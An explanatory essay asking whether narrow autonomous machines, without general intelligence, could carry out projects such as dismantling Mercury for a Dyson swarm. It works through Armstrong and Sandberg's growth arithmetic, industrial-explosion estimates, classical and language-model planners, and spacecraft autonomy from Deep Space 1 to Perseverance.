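# Could narrow autonomous machines carry out large engineering projects without general intelligence?

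## What does the question ask, and where did it come from?

Plans for very large engineering projects in space, such as making metal on the Moon or dismantling the planet Mercury for building material, usually rely on machines to do the work. People disagree about how intelligent those machines would have to be. Some think each machine needs only a fixed skill, like a car factory robot's, and that enough machines of different kinds could together do the whole job. Others think some part of the system has to handle unfamiliar problems as a human engineer does. If nobody has built an artificial mind that can do this, a working computer copy of a human brain might do instead.

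### The 2013 exchange

Both views appeared in a short exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 12 July 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?*, which questioned an economic model by the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson had asked what would happen if people learned to "upload" themselves into computers before anyone built human-level artificial intelligence. He expected uploads to multiply quickly and cheaply, wages to fall and total wealth to rise. Armstrong thought Hanson was extending standard economic assumptions to a world where they might not hold.

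Armstrong's reason for doubt was the Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. He had just written a paper on the subject with his colleague Anders Sandberg, *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They calculated that a mining operation on Mercury that powered its own growth could take the planet apart in about 31 years. In his post, Armstrong called such a project easy "given decent automation", and he counted copyable uploads as decent automation. If uploads could gather that much energy with current or near-future technology, society might change too fast for Hanson's model to describe it. Armstrong also cautioned that unforeseen friction would probably make any such transformation slower than people expect.

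One commenter did not see how uploads were relevant and thought most of the difficulties between the present day and a finished Dyson sphere "would be left largely unaffected by easy uploads". The commenter followed Armstrong's link and found only the assertion that a "decently automated manufacturing process" could take Mercury apart. One of Armstrong's recorded talks had a long passage on Dyson swarms, but the commenter found no argument about uploads there either.

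Armstrong replied that the speed comes from exponential feedback, in which collectors supply the energy to make more collectors. As long as people have "some crude way of doing all the steps", he wrote, uploads would let them automate the whole process and start the loop. But uploading an engineer does not provide a mine, a smelter or a launcher, and if nobody knows even a crude way to refine metal on Mercury, a thousand copies of the engineer would first have to invent one. The reply therefore works for a reader who already grants that every step is possible and that the project is short of workers to repeat the steps, but the commenter had not granted this.

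A commenter raised the opposite objection, asking why the project would need an exponentially growing number of human-equivalent minds, and "why not much stupider robots?" Armstrong answered that robots would be enough if they were capable of the work, but he thought it might be hard to get "current AI" to handle setting up factories, keeping them running and "dealing with problems". People already do all of this, he reasoned, so uploads would too.

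Armstrong said that humans are known to be able to do the work, which makes a copied human a safe choice and leaves open whether robots could do it. He did not say that the work requires a humanlike mind. A year earlier, in a 2012 lecture described in the Space.com article *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, he had assigned the entire building process to automated, self-replicating machines. His doubt about "current AI" was about the AI of 2013, so anyone who wants to rely on it now has to check whether it still holds.

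Commenters in the thread also disagreed about what counts as automated. One wrote that uploads are people, so a process that involves them "isn't 'automated'". Someone replied that this was a dispute over definitions and didn't lead to any different predictions, but the objection matters more than that reply suggests.

If "automation" covers both welding robots and copied engineers, then "easy given decent automation" could mean either that machines can do the job or that the job is easy for anyone with an unlimited supply of engineers. The second is a much weaker claim about machines.

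### Narrow systems, general intelligence and emulated brains

A narrow system is a machine or program designed in advance for a stated range of tasks and conditions. Outside that range, it must stop or call for help. For example, a robot arm that spot-welds car bodies moves a welding gun to the same points on every body, while clamps hold the panels in position and a fence keeps people out. If a panel is missing or the gun sticks to the metal, a sensor trips, the arm halts and a technician comes. Engineers use the term "structured environment" for a workplace arranged to keep unexpected events rare. An event outside the system's range, such as a missing panel, is an exception.

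Narrow does not mean weak. A chess program can beat every living player and still be unable to weld anything.

General intelligence is the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks across many fields, as people do. The technician has this ability, so she may work out that the gun sticks because a supplier has changed the coating on the steel, even if no manual mentions that possibility.

Whole brain emulation would obtain this ability by copying a brain. An emulation, or upload, is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Someone replying in the 2013 thread pointed out that an uploaded mining engineer would have the same abilities as the original engineer, and that the advantage would come from running many copies.

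Some designers of self-copying machines have expected to need far less than human-level computing power. The book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates the computing needs of proposed medical nanorobots, machines small enough to work inside the body. An artificial red blood cell might need about a thousand operations per second and an artificial white cell about a million. Robots that repair cells might need between a million and a billion, which the book puts four to nine orders of magnitude below a human-equivalent computer. Nobody has built these devices, and the estimates cover only the computing they would do while working, not the human effort needed to design them.

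### Intelligence at design time and at run time

Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn, which has no mind, as in essence a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory to produce more acorns. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram. Natural selection did the equivalent of the design work before any particular acorn existed. They also count a crewed spaceship as a self-copying machine if it carries human couples, life support, large databases and an onboard factory. Such a ship would weigh thousands of tons and have its engineers aboard throughout the voyage. A 500-ton probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 falls between the acorn and the ship. It would take 500 years to copy itself and, they say, would need only "basic AI".

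These cases differ in when the intelligence is applied. At design time, people decide what the machines will do, write the programs and choose the site. At run time, the system has only the intelligence it carries or that somebody can send it. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication*, a paper on settling the Moon cheaply, describes a general-purpose automated factory, served by robotic devices, that could manufacture a copy of itself "if programmed appropriately". Meeting that condition takes most of the design-time intelligence, because someone has to foresee the operations and write them down.

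The open disagreement is about whether the machines need general intelligence while they operate. Nobody in the 2013 thread suggested that stupid robots could invent themselves. Designers can reduce the need for intelligence during operation by surveying the ground, levelling the roads, standardising the parts and writing a procedure for every fault they can think of beforehand, but only as far as their knowledge of the site allows. Comparing a replicator to an acorn makes the task look easier than it is, because the acorn's ancestors had millions of years of trials in soil, air and rain, and an oak can lose nearly all its acorns and still leave descendants. A lunar factory would get a handful of attempts, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves expect a replicator to land somewhere less hospitable than an acorn does.

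### Three claims about what is enough

The statement that narrow machines are enough can mean at least three things, depending on what people still do once the machines are running.

Under supervised operation, narrow machines do the routine work while people design the system and handle problems the machines cannot. The people may work on site or control the machines remotely (teleoperation). A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon and several minutes to reach Mercury. A supervisor on Earth could therefore slowly steer a stuck digger on the Moon, but could only send instructions to one on Mercury and wait minutes for the result.

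Unattended operation means narrow machines run for long periods with nobody on site or on call. The plant would not have to diagnose every failure. It could abandon a broken digger and send out a spare, as long as there are spares left and the same fault does not stop them all.

In self-extending operation, the system also redesigns its machines and methods for conditions its makers did not foresee. A plant built for one kind of lunar soil might have to develop a new process when it reaches another. By definition, a single narrow machine cannot do this, because unforeseen conditions lie outside its range. The claim must therefore be about a collection of narrow systems, some of them design programs, whose combined range is wider than any single member's.

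Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next. A mine that runs driverless trucks with a dozen operators in its control room supports the claim about supervised operation but provides little evidence about the other two claims.

The difference matters most when the machines multiply. If one person can look after 100 machines, and the number of machines then doubles twenty times, there will be about 105 million machines, which need slightly more than a million supervisors. To keep the staff at one person, the intervention rate (how often a person has to step in per hour of machine work) would have to halve with every doubling. A seemingly small need for human help can therefore limit a project that depends on exponential growth. This is the strongest argument for Armstrong's uploads, since supervisors who can be copied could grow in number along with the machines.

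### The jobs in a lunar plant

Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. A simplified plant of that kind digs soil, extracts metal from it, makes parts and assembles machines. Its jobs are planning (deciding what to do and in what order), sensing (finding out the state of the ground, the material or a machine), manipulation (moving and handling things) and machine construction (making parts and turning them into a working machine).

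| Stage | Job | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Digging soil | Choose the next patch and a route to it | Planning |
| | Detect rocks, slopes and other vehicles | Sensing |
| | Fill the bucket and tip the load into a hopper | Manipulation |
| Extracting metal | Schedule batches to match the power supply | Planning |
| | Measure the composition of the soil and the heat of the furnace | Sensing |
| | Clear a blocked feed pipe | Manipulation |
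| Making parts | Work out which parts the plant will need, and when | Planning |
| | Cast, cut or print the parts | Machine construction |
| | Check each part against its drawing | Sensing |
| Assembling machines | Pick up, align and fasten parts, including cables | Manipulation |
| | Produce a complete digger, with its motors and electronics | Machine construction |
| | Test the digger before it starts work | Sensing |

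Each row describes a task that somebody could specify in advance, which makes it a candidate for a narrow system. Problems are often harder to specify in advance. Suppose the digger starts bringing in half its usual load. The bucket's teeth may have worn down, the ground may have become harder, a motor may be failing, or the scale may be wrong. Finding and fixing the cause could take a new measurement, a change to the digging schedule, and a replacement part with someone or something to fit it. Armstrong's phrase "dealing with problems" covers this kind of work, but the table has no row for it.

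## What does the best-known plan for taking a planet apart assume about automation?

The Mercury calculation that Armstrong linked to in 2013 doesn't include dealing with problems either. It takes up a few pages of *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about the absence of visible alien civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that this absence is stranger than most people think, because a civilisation not far ahead of ours could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Launching the probes would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. A Dyson swarm built from Mercury's material would capture that energy.

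### Exploratory engineering

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. It means working out which machines known physics allows and people could plausibly build one day. Nesov explains in *Exploratory Engineering* that an exploratory design leads only to an understanding of what some future factory could produce, whereas an ordinary engineering design leads to a product.

Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes an example from Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking skills to build a large space vehicle, but physicists already understood rocket propulsion well enough to calculate what one would do. Such a calculation gives a lower bound, because if one crude design works on paper, future engineers should be able to do at least that well.

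The method is much weaker at showing when or how people could build such a machine. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that showing physics allows a machine is far easier than showing people could plausibly build it. They adopt two premises to fill this gap.

The first premise is that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does. Since cells and brains exist, Armstrong and Sandberg think self-replicators and artificial intelligence will plausibly be available "over the next few millennia, one way or another". Programmed cells or modified animal brains would count as well as robots.

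The plan's second premise is that "any task that can be performed, can be automated", including building new machines and factories. On this view, size alone is no obstacle. In the lecture described in *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, Armstrong compared taking a planet apart to taking an asteroid apart "again, and again, and again".

The second premise doesn't show whether narrow machines are enough, because the machine that takes over a task may be as intelligent as the person who did it. Armstrong's phrase "decent automation" is ambiguous in the same way. The allowance of millennia also affects how to read the famous figure of 31 years, which covers only the time from a working automated system to a finished swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg give no date for the automated system itself.

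### From one square kilometre to a swarm

Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury that threw material into orbit, where a factory would turn it into solar collectors. It would be very expensive, and they doubt that anyone would try. Their calculation describes "a fully automated version of this process" and makes five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they catch, after concentrating it, converting it and beaming it to Mercury.
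2. The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
3. A tenth of the available energy throws material into space, for instance with mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing the material, or is waste.
4. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

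The growth step can be calculated with simple multiplication and division. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of that, 3 gigawatts, reaches the machines, and a tenth of their share, 0.3 gigawatts, lifts rock. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the launcher throws about 33 kilograms a second, which is 2,900 tonnes a day, or about 5.3 million tonnes in five years.

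Half of this material, 2.6 million tonnes, becomes collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate a collector's weight by spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit. This gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the weight of a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. At that weight, the original square kilometre of collectors produces about 670 square kilometres of new ones, and each of those can do the same over the next five years.

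The finished swarm has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. The number of five-year cycles it takes to get there is

ln(4.2 × 10¹⁶) / ln(670) ≈ 5.9

so the machines finish during the sixth cycle, after about 29 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's own model gives 31 years and 85 days. Growth of this kind leaves nearly all the work until the end. After 25 years the machines have used about a third of one per cent of the planet, and they take apart the rest in a little over four years.

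Energy is hardly a constraint. On these figures, a collector takes less than three days to supply enough energy to make and launch its replacement. The five-year processing time determines how fast the project can go, and that single figure has to cover all the refining, manufacture and assembly.

### How far the date moves

The same arithmetic shows what happens if Armstrong and Sandberg were too optimistic.

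| Change to the assumptions | Growth in each cycle | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670-fold | 29 |
| First array is 100 times smaller | 670-fold | 33 |
| 90% of the usable mass goes into machinery | 67-fold | 45 |
| Processing takes ten years | 1,350-fold | 53 |
| Processing takes ten years and 90% of the usable mass goes into machinery | 135-fold | 78 |

In the third row, the plan includes nine tonnes of diggers, furnaces and launchers for every tonne of collectors, where the original includes none. The project takes only 16 years longer, because multiplying by 67 a few more times makes up the difference. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details don't matter much as long as the feedback loop works, and they are right about changes like these.

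Counting in five-year batches makes the plan look slightly faster than it should, because rock launched from Mercury on the last day of a cycle is counted as a working collector the next day. If every load instead takes five years after launch to become a collector, then under the original assumptions Mercury would be fully dismantled in about 36 years and the swarm would be complete in about 41.

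Heat does far more damage to the schedule. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post that checks this part of the plan, starts from the Stefan–Boltzmann law. A surface of area A and temperature T radiates power

P = σAT⁴

where σ is a constant. If Mercury received the Sun's whole output as heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, and the most heat-resistant material the post could find melts at around 4,000. The post concludes that the machines would reach their heat limit about two decades into the project and then need decades to millennia more. For example, a surface at 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of Mercury's rock and iron, radiates about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If the machines can spend only that much power on lifting, taking the planet apart takes about 850 years.

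Much lighter collectors might avoid the problem, because the swarm would then need only a small part of the planet. Otherwise the exponential growth stops with most of Mercury still in place, and the machines spend centuries repairing and replacing one another unattended, much longer than the 31 years in the plan.

The Mercury schedule is much faster than the one proposed for a smaller project. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* proposes 5.5 billion satellites around Mars that would generate 18.35 terawatts, the world's power consumption in 2019, within fifty years of the start of construction. On the Mercury schedule, the collectors would deliver about 75 times as much power after ten years.

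### Labour, breakdowns and imported parts

In the Mercury calculation, growth depends only on power, material and the five-year wait. It has no term for labour, breakdowns or parts from Earth. Unlike the changes in the table, some of these factors can stop the growth altogether.

Breakdowns barely slow growth as long as the machines can handle them. If every collector failed after five years, each cycle would multiply the collector area by about 673 instead of 674. Problems arise when a machine needs something the system cannot make more of as it grows.

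If each square kilometre of collectors, which weighs about 3,900 tonnes, needed one gram of electronics from Earth, the complete swarm would need 42 billion tonnes. If Earth sent 1,000 tonnes a year, the machines could add at most a billion square kilometres a year. They would reach this limit in the fourth cycle, after which the area would grow by the same amount every year. The swarm would take about 42 million years to finish. A fixed number of repair hours per machine would have the same effect if the number of people who can do the repairs stayed the same.

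The Mercury plan needs machines that can supply almost everything for themselves, a much higher standard than "fully automated" suggests. A factory on Earth can count as highly automated with a few technicians on each shift and regular deliveries of spare parts. The plan requires practically no technicians or deliveries per machine. To support this assumption, Armstrong and Sandberg cite NASA's lunar factory design and say they expect future generations to do better.

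Armstrong's phrase "again, and again, and again" also makes the work sound more uniform than it would be. He and Sandberg note that Mercury's core contains more iron than its surface, so the first collectors may have to use less iron. They also wonder how to cool the core during the work, and they expect placing collectors to become harder as the orbits fill up. If the machines strip the planet evenly, they will have removed a layer only a few kilometres deep after 25 years. They will then have about four years to remove the rest, at depths where nobody has ever worked.

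Narrow machines could manage this if their designers knew in advance what each layer would be like. If the designers were wrong about the deeper layers, the machines would have to develop new tools and methods for material they had never handled, which is self-extending operation. They would have very little time to do this, because on this schedule a year's delay near the end would idle nearly the whole swarm.

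### Estimates that say what the AI can do

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but rarely about how hard it is to build particular technologies. It recommends that researchers pick a technology, define it concretely and state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they can control. Researchers should then estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need.

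Epoch AI calls Armstrong and Sandberg's work a striking example of exploratory engineering, but wants explicit assumptions about AI added to it. In the Mercury plan, those assumptions are only the words "fully automated", so a reader cannot vary them to see how the result changes, as they can with the processing time.

The essay defends the general method with two successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits it picked examples that suit its case. In both cases, people did all the building and solved the manufacturing problems as they arose. The examples are good evidence that physics can show what is possible well in advance, but they don't support the premise that machines could do the building.

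Epoch AI argues that we can work out some of what a superintelligence could build without modeling it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, then smarter ones could too. Researchers could use the same reasoning to ask how much narrow machines alone could build, but the estimates below all assume something much more capable.

The one public example Epoch AI could think of is by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) describes a solar power system on Earth designed to reproduce itself as quickly as possible. The panels are thin plastic films that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. They weigh about 100 grams per square metre and need to last only a year, because a system that grows this fast replaces its equipment long before a normal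 solar panel would wear out.

With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to build it. The factories also take energy and time to build, which brings the shortest doubling time to 16 days. Across several versions of the design, that time stays between about ten days and a month, even with delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain. Armstrong and Sandberg's five years of processing look very cautious by comparison, though Binder's design can use Earth's air, water and ores.

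These weeks depend on how Binder accounts for labour. For most of the equipment, he takes the hours a human crew would need to install it, gives the job to a robot that uses one kilowatt, and counts the electricity. A transmission tower needs 24 hours of work per tonne, or 24 kilowatt-hours, which is less than one per cent of the energy it takes to make the steel. Labour uses this little energy only if a robot can put up a tower as fast as the crew can. Binder assumes that it can, and that such robots are abundant. He also warns that vehicles, robots and computer chips need longer supply chains than solar panels do, and may limit growth more than energy does.

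Binder estimates slower growth for the economy as a whole. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, along with figures on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. Binder calculates from these how fast all the industries together could expand if they reinvested everything they produced and robots did all the work. He also counts construction delays, which the Mercury calculation covers only with its five-year wait, and the cost of the robots and their computers, which the Mercury calculation leaves out. He estimates that the industries would double in size about once a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects and factories run no harder than they do now, doubling would take a little over two years.

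One commenter expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, but added that he had not looked into chips in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide a problem.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also argues that if one task in 20 still needs people, workers from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. He expects that by then somebody will probably have found a way to automate the remaining tasks.

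This is a reasonable answer for an economy that starts with millions of workers and needs a few doublings. Twenty-fold growth takes a little over four doublings, but the Mercury plan needs about 55. The plan would pass 20-fold growth during the first wave of new collectors, and it has no large workforce to move between jobs. It would depend almost entirely on people soon automating the last tasks, as Binder expects.

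Binder also makes a strong assumption, that there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that any system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought his analyses show that such growth is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". They are even weaker evidence about narrow machines, because they assume general intelligence.

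Davidson and Hadshar make a similar assumption in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note. In their first stage, AI systems direct human manual workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. This nearly reverses supervised operation, since AI does the cognitive work and people do the routine work. In the second stage, robots take over the manual work, and in the third, very small machines build things even faster.

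For the second stage, they estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. US manufacturing produces value each year equal to roughly half of its physical capital, so at that rate the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. They think very capable AI managers could shorten this. An appendix to the same note gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The gap between these estimates matters little for Earth's economy over a century, but 55 doublings would take about half a century at the first rate and well over a hundred years at the second.

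They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers the fruit fly comparison weak evidence on its own, and fruit flies don't need to make computer chips or steel to reproduce. The initial estimate also assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

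Davidson and Hadshar picture many kinds of machine spread across a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, with AI systems directing the process. They don't expect any single robot to build a copy of itself.

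## Can narrow planners organise thousands of dependent steps?

A network of specialised machines and factories needs something to decide which machine does what, and in what order. Computer scientists have written programs for this, called automated planners, since about 1970. A planner takes a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It is a narrow system because it can use only the facts and actions people give it.

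### How a planner finds a sequence

A planner represents the world as a state, which is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before a machine can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

Suppose a lunar rover has to bring soil to a furnace. The furnace and a charger are at the base, and the soil is in a pit a short drive away. The rover's battery holds up to three units of charge. The rover starts at the base with one unit and an empty bucket, and it can take four actions.

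| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Rover at base | Battery rises to 3 |
| Drive to the other site | Battery at 1 or more | Rover at the other site, battery falls by 1 |
| Dig | Rover at pit, bucket empty, battery at 1 or more | Bucket full, battery falls by 1 |
| Feed furnace | Rover at base, bucket full | Bucket empty, furnace loaded |

The goal is a loaded furnace. From the starting state, the rover can charge or drive. If it drives, it reaches the pit with a flat battery and can do nothing more, so the planner abandons that branch. If it charges first, it reaches the pit with two units left. It can then dig, haul the soil back with its last unit and feed the furnace, which completes a five-step plan.

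This problem has only 32 possible states (two places, four battery levels, a full or empty bucket, and a loaded or empty furnace), so a computer could check them all. With ten rovers there are more than a trillion, so planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the promising ones first. They often get the estimate by solving an easier problem in which facts never stop being true. In that version, the rover still counts as being at the base after it drives to the pit, and its battery never drains. The estimate for the starting state is three steps (drive, dig, feed) when the real answer is five, but it takes very little computation. This method also identifies the stranded rover immediately, since a rover at the pit with a flat battery can do nothing even in the easier version.

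Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file describes the kinds of objects and the actions, and a second file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The same planner can plan for rovers, lifts or warehouses if somebody supplies the files.

### Hierarchies, schedules and movements

If the furnace needs a load every two hours, it will use about 177 loads during the two weeks of lunar daylight. At five steps a load, that makes nearly 900 steps, and about 11,000 over a year. A hierarchical task network lets the planner avoid searching through all these steps at once. Engineers write methods that break large tasks into smaller ones. One method might split "supply the furnace" into 177 deliveries, and another might split each delivery into its five basic steps. A task can have several methods. The rover might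 get its soil from the pit or, when the pit is in shadow, from a stockpile. The planner picks a method whose conditions are met and tries another if the first doesn't lead to a complete plan.

Much of the intelligence in such a system is in the methods, which people usually write. If nobody wrote the stockpile method, a planner limited to the written methods will find no way to supply the furnace, even if there is a heap of soil next to it.

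Scheduling adds time and shared resources to planning. Suppose rovers share one charger, and each trip takes two hours of charging plus three hours for everything else. One rover delivers a load every five hours, and two rovers deliver one every two and a half. Three rovers would need the charger for six hours in every five, so they have to queue, and the plant gets a load every two hours. A fourth rover adds nothing, because the charger is already always busy. Scheduling programs handle thousands of constraints like this one. They can often also prove how close a schedule is to the best possible by using limits such as the charger's maximum of one load every two hours.

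Both methods treat "feed furnace" as a single step, although the rover has to swing a loaded bucket over a hopper without hitting anything. Task-and-motion planning searches for the actions and the movements together. The task planner proposes an action, and a motion planner looks for a collision-free path. It often does this by trying random positions of the arm, discarding those that hit something and connecting the rest. If a crate blocks the hopper, the motion planner finds no path, and the task planner must add a step to move the crate. This kind of motion planner usually cannot prove that no path exists, so it stops after a time limit and may miss a narrow gap. It also needs an accurate three-dimensional model of everything nearby.

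### Worst cases and ordinary cases

In theory, planning is extremely hard. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is an early planning notation on which PDDL builds, and "propositional" means that every fact is a plain true-or-false statement. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every such problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

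Planning can be hard even when each action is simple. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, found that planning stays PSPACE-complete even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. Plans can also be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with 30 discs takes more than a billion moves.

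But these proofs are about the worst case, and a mine is unlikely to be that hard. Its deliveries barely depend on each other, most mistakes can be undone by driving back and recharging, and any plan that works will do, even if it isn't the shortest. The plant's designers can also remove difficulties, for example by adding a second charger at the pit so that the rover in the example could never strand itself there.

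Test results fit this explanation, and they show that the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a plan is to find. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three classical planners on 45 new problems in each of eight domains, allowing one processor core and half an hour per problem. All three solved every problem in which a lift carries passengers to their floors, with up to 470 passengers and plans of up to about 1,400 steps. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the best planner solved 22 of 45, although the plans were shorter. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so an early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable.

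Planning gets harder when a project has no slack. If the charger, the road and the furnace all run at full capacity, rescheduling one delivery disrupts many others. Engineers had this problem with the first spacecraft that planned its own work.

### Planners that have flown

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe that was testing new technologies on its way to an asteroid. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that operators normally sent a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands. They gave goals to Remote Agent instead.

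Remote Agent had four parts. A mission manager took the goals for the next period from a long-range list. A planner turned them into a timed plan, and an executive broke each activity into basic commands and sent them. A diagnosis program compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its parts, worked out what had failed and suggested a repair. If the executive could not carry out or repair a plan, it put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. Remote Agent could use at most 45% of the spacecraft's 20-megahertz processor.

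The team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months of testing. Then, about two months before the flight, managers asked for less engine time and told the team not to switch off the camera, so the team shortened the test from six days to two. This left no spare time between activities, and in some situations the planner could no longer find a plan within its time limit. The tests had also assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. The team redesigned the flight test to avoid the situations that caused trouble.

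The flight test began on 17 May. The engineers simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, and Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on. The next morning, Remote Agent failed to shut down the engine on time. Because the code lacked a safeguard, two parts of the executive running at the same time were each waiting for a signal from the other. Nayak and colleagues report that this had not happened once in thousands of chances on the ground.

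Engineers stopped the experiment, found the cause the same day and wrote a fix, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario in about ten hours. Remote Agent ran it that Friday and completed the remaining objectives, despite another software problem that left it with a wrong record of the engine's state.

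Both problems came from the software around the planner, not from its search. People on Earth diagnosed the deadlock, which Remote Agent's own diagnosis program could not repair. The team had chosen all the simulated failures. According to NASA JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, the software gave up and waited for help from Earth when a problem was too serious for it. Bernard, an engineer on the project, told the journalist McHale that Remote Agent could not learn or replace a human.

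Later systems ran for much longer. In January 2004 a planner began working on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite, as part of the software described in NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*. In NASA JPL's example, the planner schedules an image of the volcano Etna, and other software on board checks it for fresh lava. If there is some, the satellite sends the image to Earth, and if not, the planner gets the next target on the list as its new goal. The developers told Space.com, in *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*, that the mission's yearly cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million. The remaining cost suggests that people still had plenty to do.

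The Perseverance rover on Mars has used an onboard planner since October 2023. According to *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025), the planner makes a new schedule in response to surprises such as unexpected temperatures or battery performance, or activities that fail or finish early or late. To save computing time, it does not move an activity it has already placed, according to a NASA JPL presentation (2025). This can rule out a schedule that a fuller search would have found, so operators on Earth need to know the order in which it places activities.

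These planners support the claim about supervised operation and, to some extent, the claim about unattended operation over hours or days. However, they schedule the activities of a single machine, from a list that people wrote.

### Language models as planners

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic. Human drivers normally study the terrain and choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used images and slope data from orbit to identify boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

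The engineers supplied the model with data and experience from years of driving, then ran its commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL describes the route as created without input from human route planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that the drivers reviewed it and made small changes. Ground-level pictures that the model had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. The rover's navigation software could also steer around obstacles between waypoints.

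Anthropic reports that JPL engineers estimate that using Claude to plan rover drives will halve planning time. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would plan a dangerous one. Claude is not a narrow system, since nobody fixed its range of tasks in advance, but JPL gave it one narrow job and checked the result before using it.

Until recently, language models did badly on standard planning problems. On the 360 problems that Corrêa and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but GPT-5 solved 205 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar words.

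The classical planners look better as a group. Choosing the best of the three for each domain gives 253 solved problems. Running all three in parallel on every problem would solve at least that many, using three processor cores and no language model. In the domain most like space work, where several rovers visit sites, collect samples and send data, the best classical planner solved 34 of 45 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Newer language models may have closed this gap, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models use vastly more computing power than the planners and cannot guarantee a valid plan. A separate program had to check every plan the language models produced.

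*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of planning are hard for language models. It tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Larger models, and models that reasoned step by step, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but little better at judging whether a goal can still be reached. In the rover example, a model might correctly judge that the rover can drive to the pit on one unit of charge but miss that it could not then return. The leading models are much larger than those tested and may not share this weakness.

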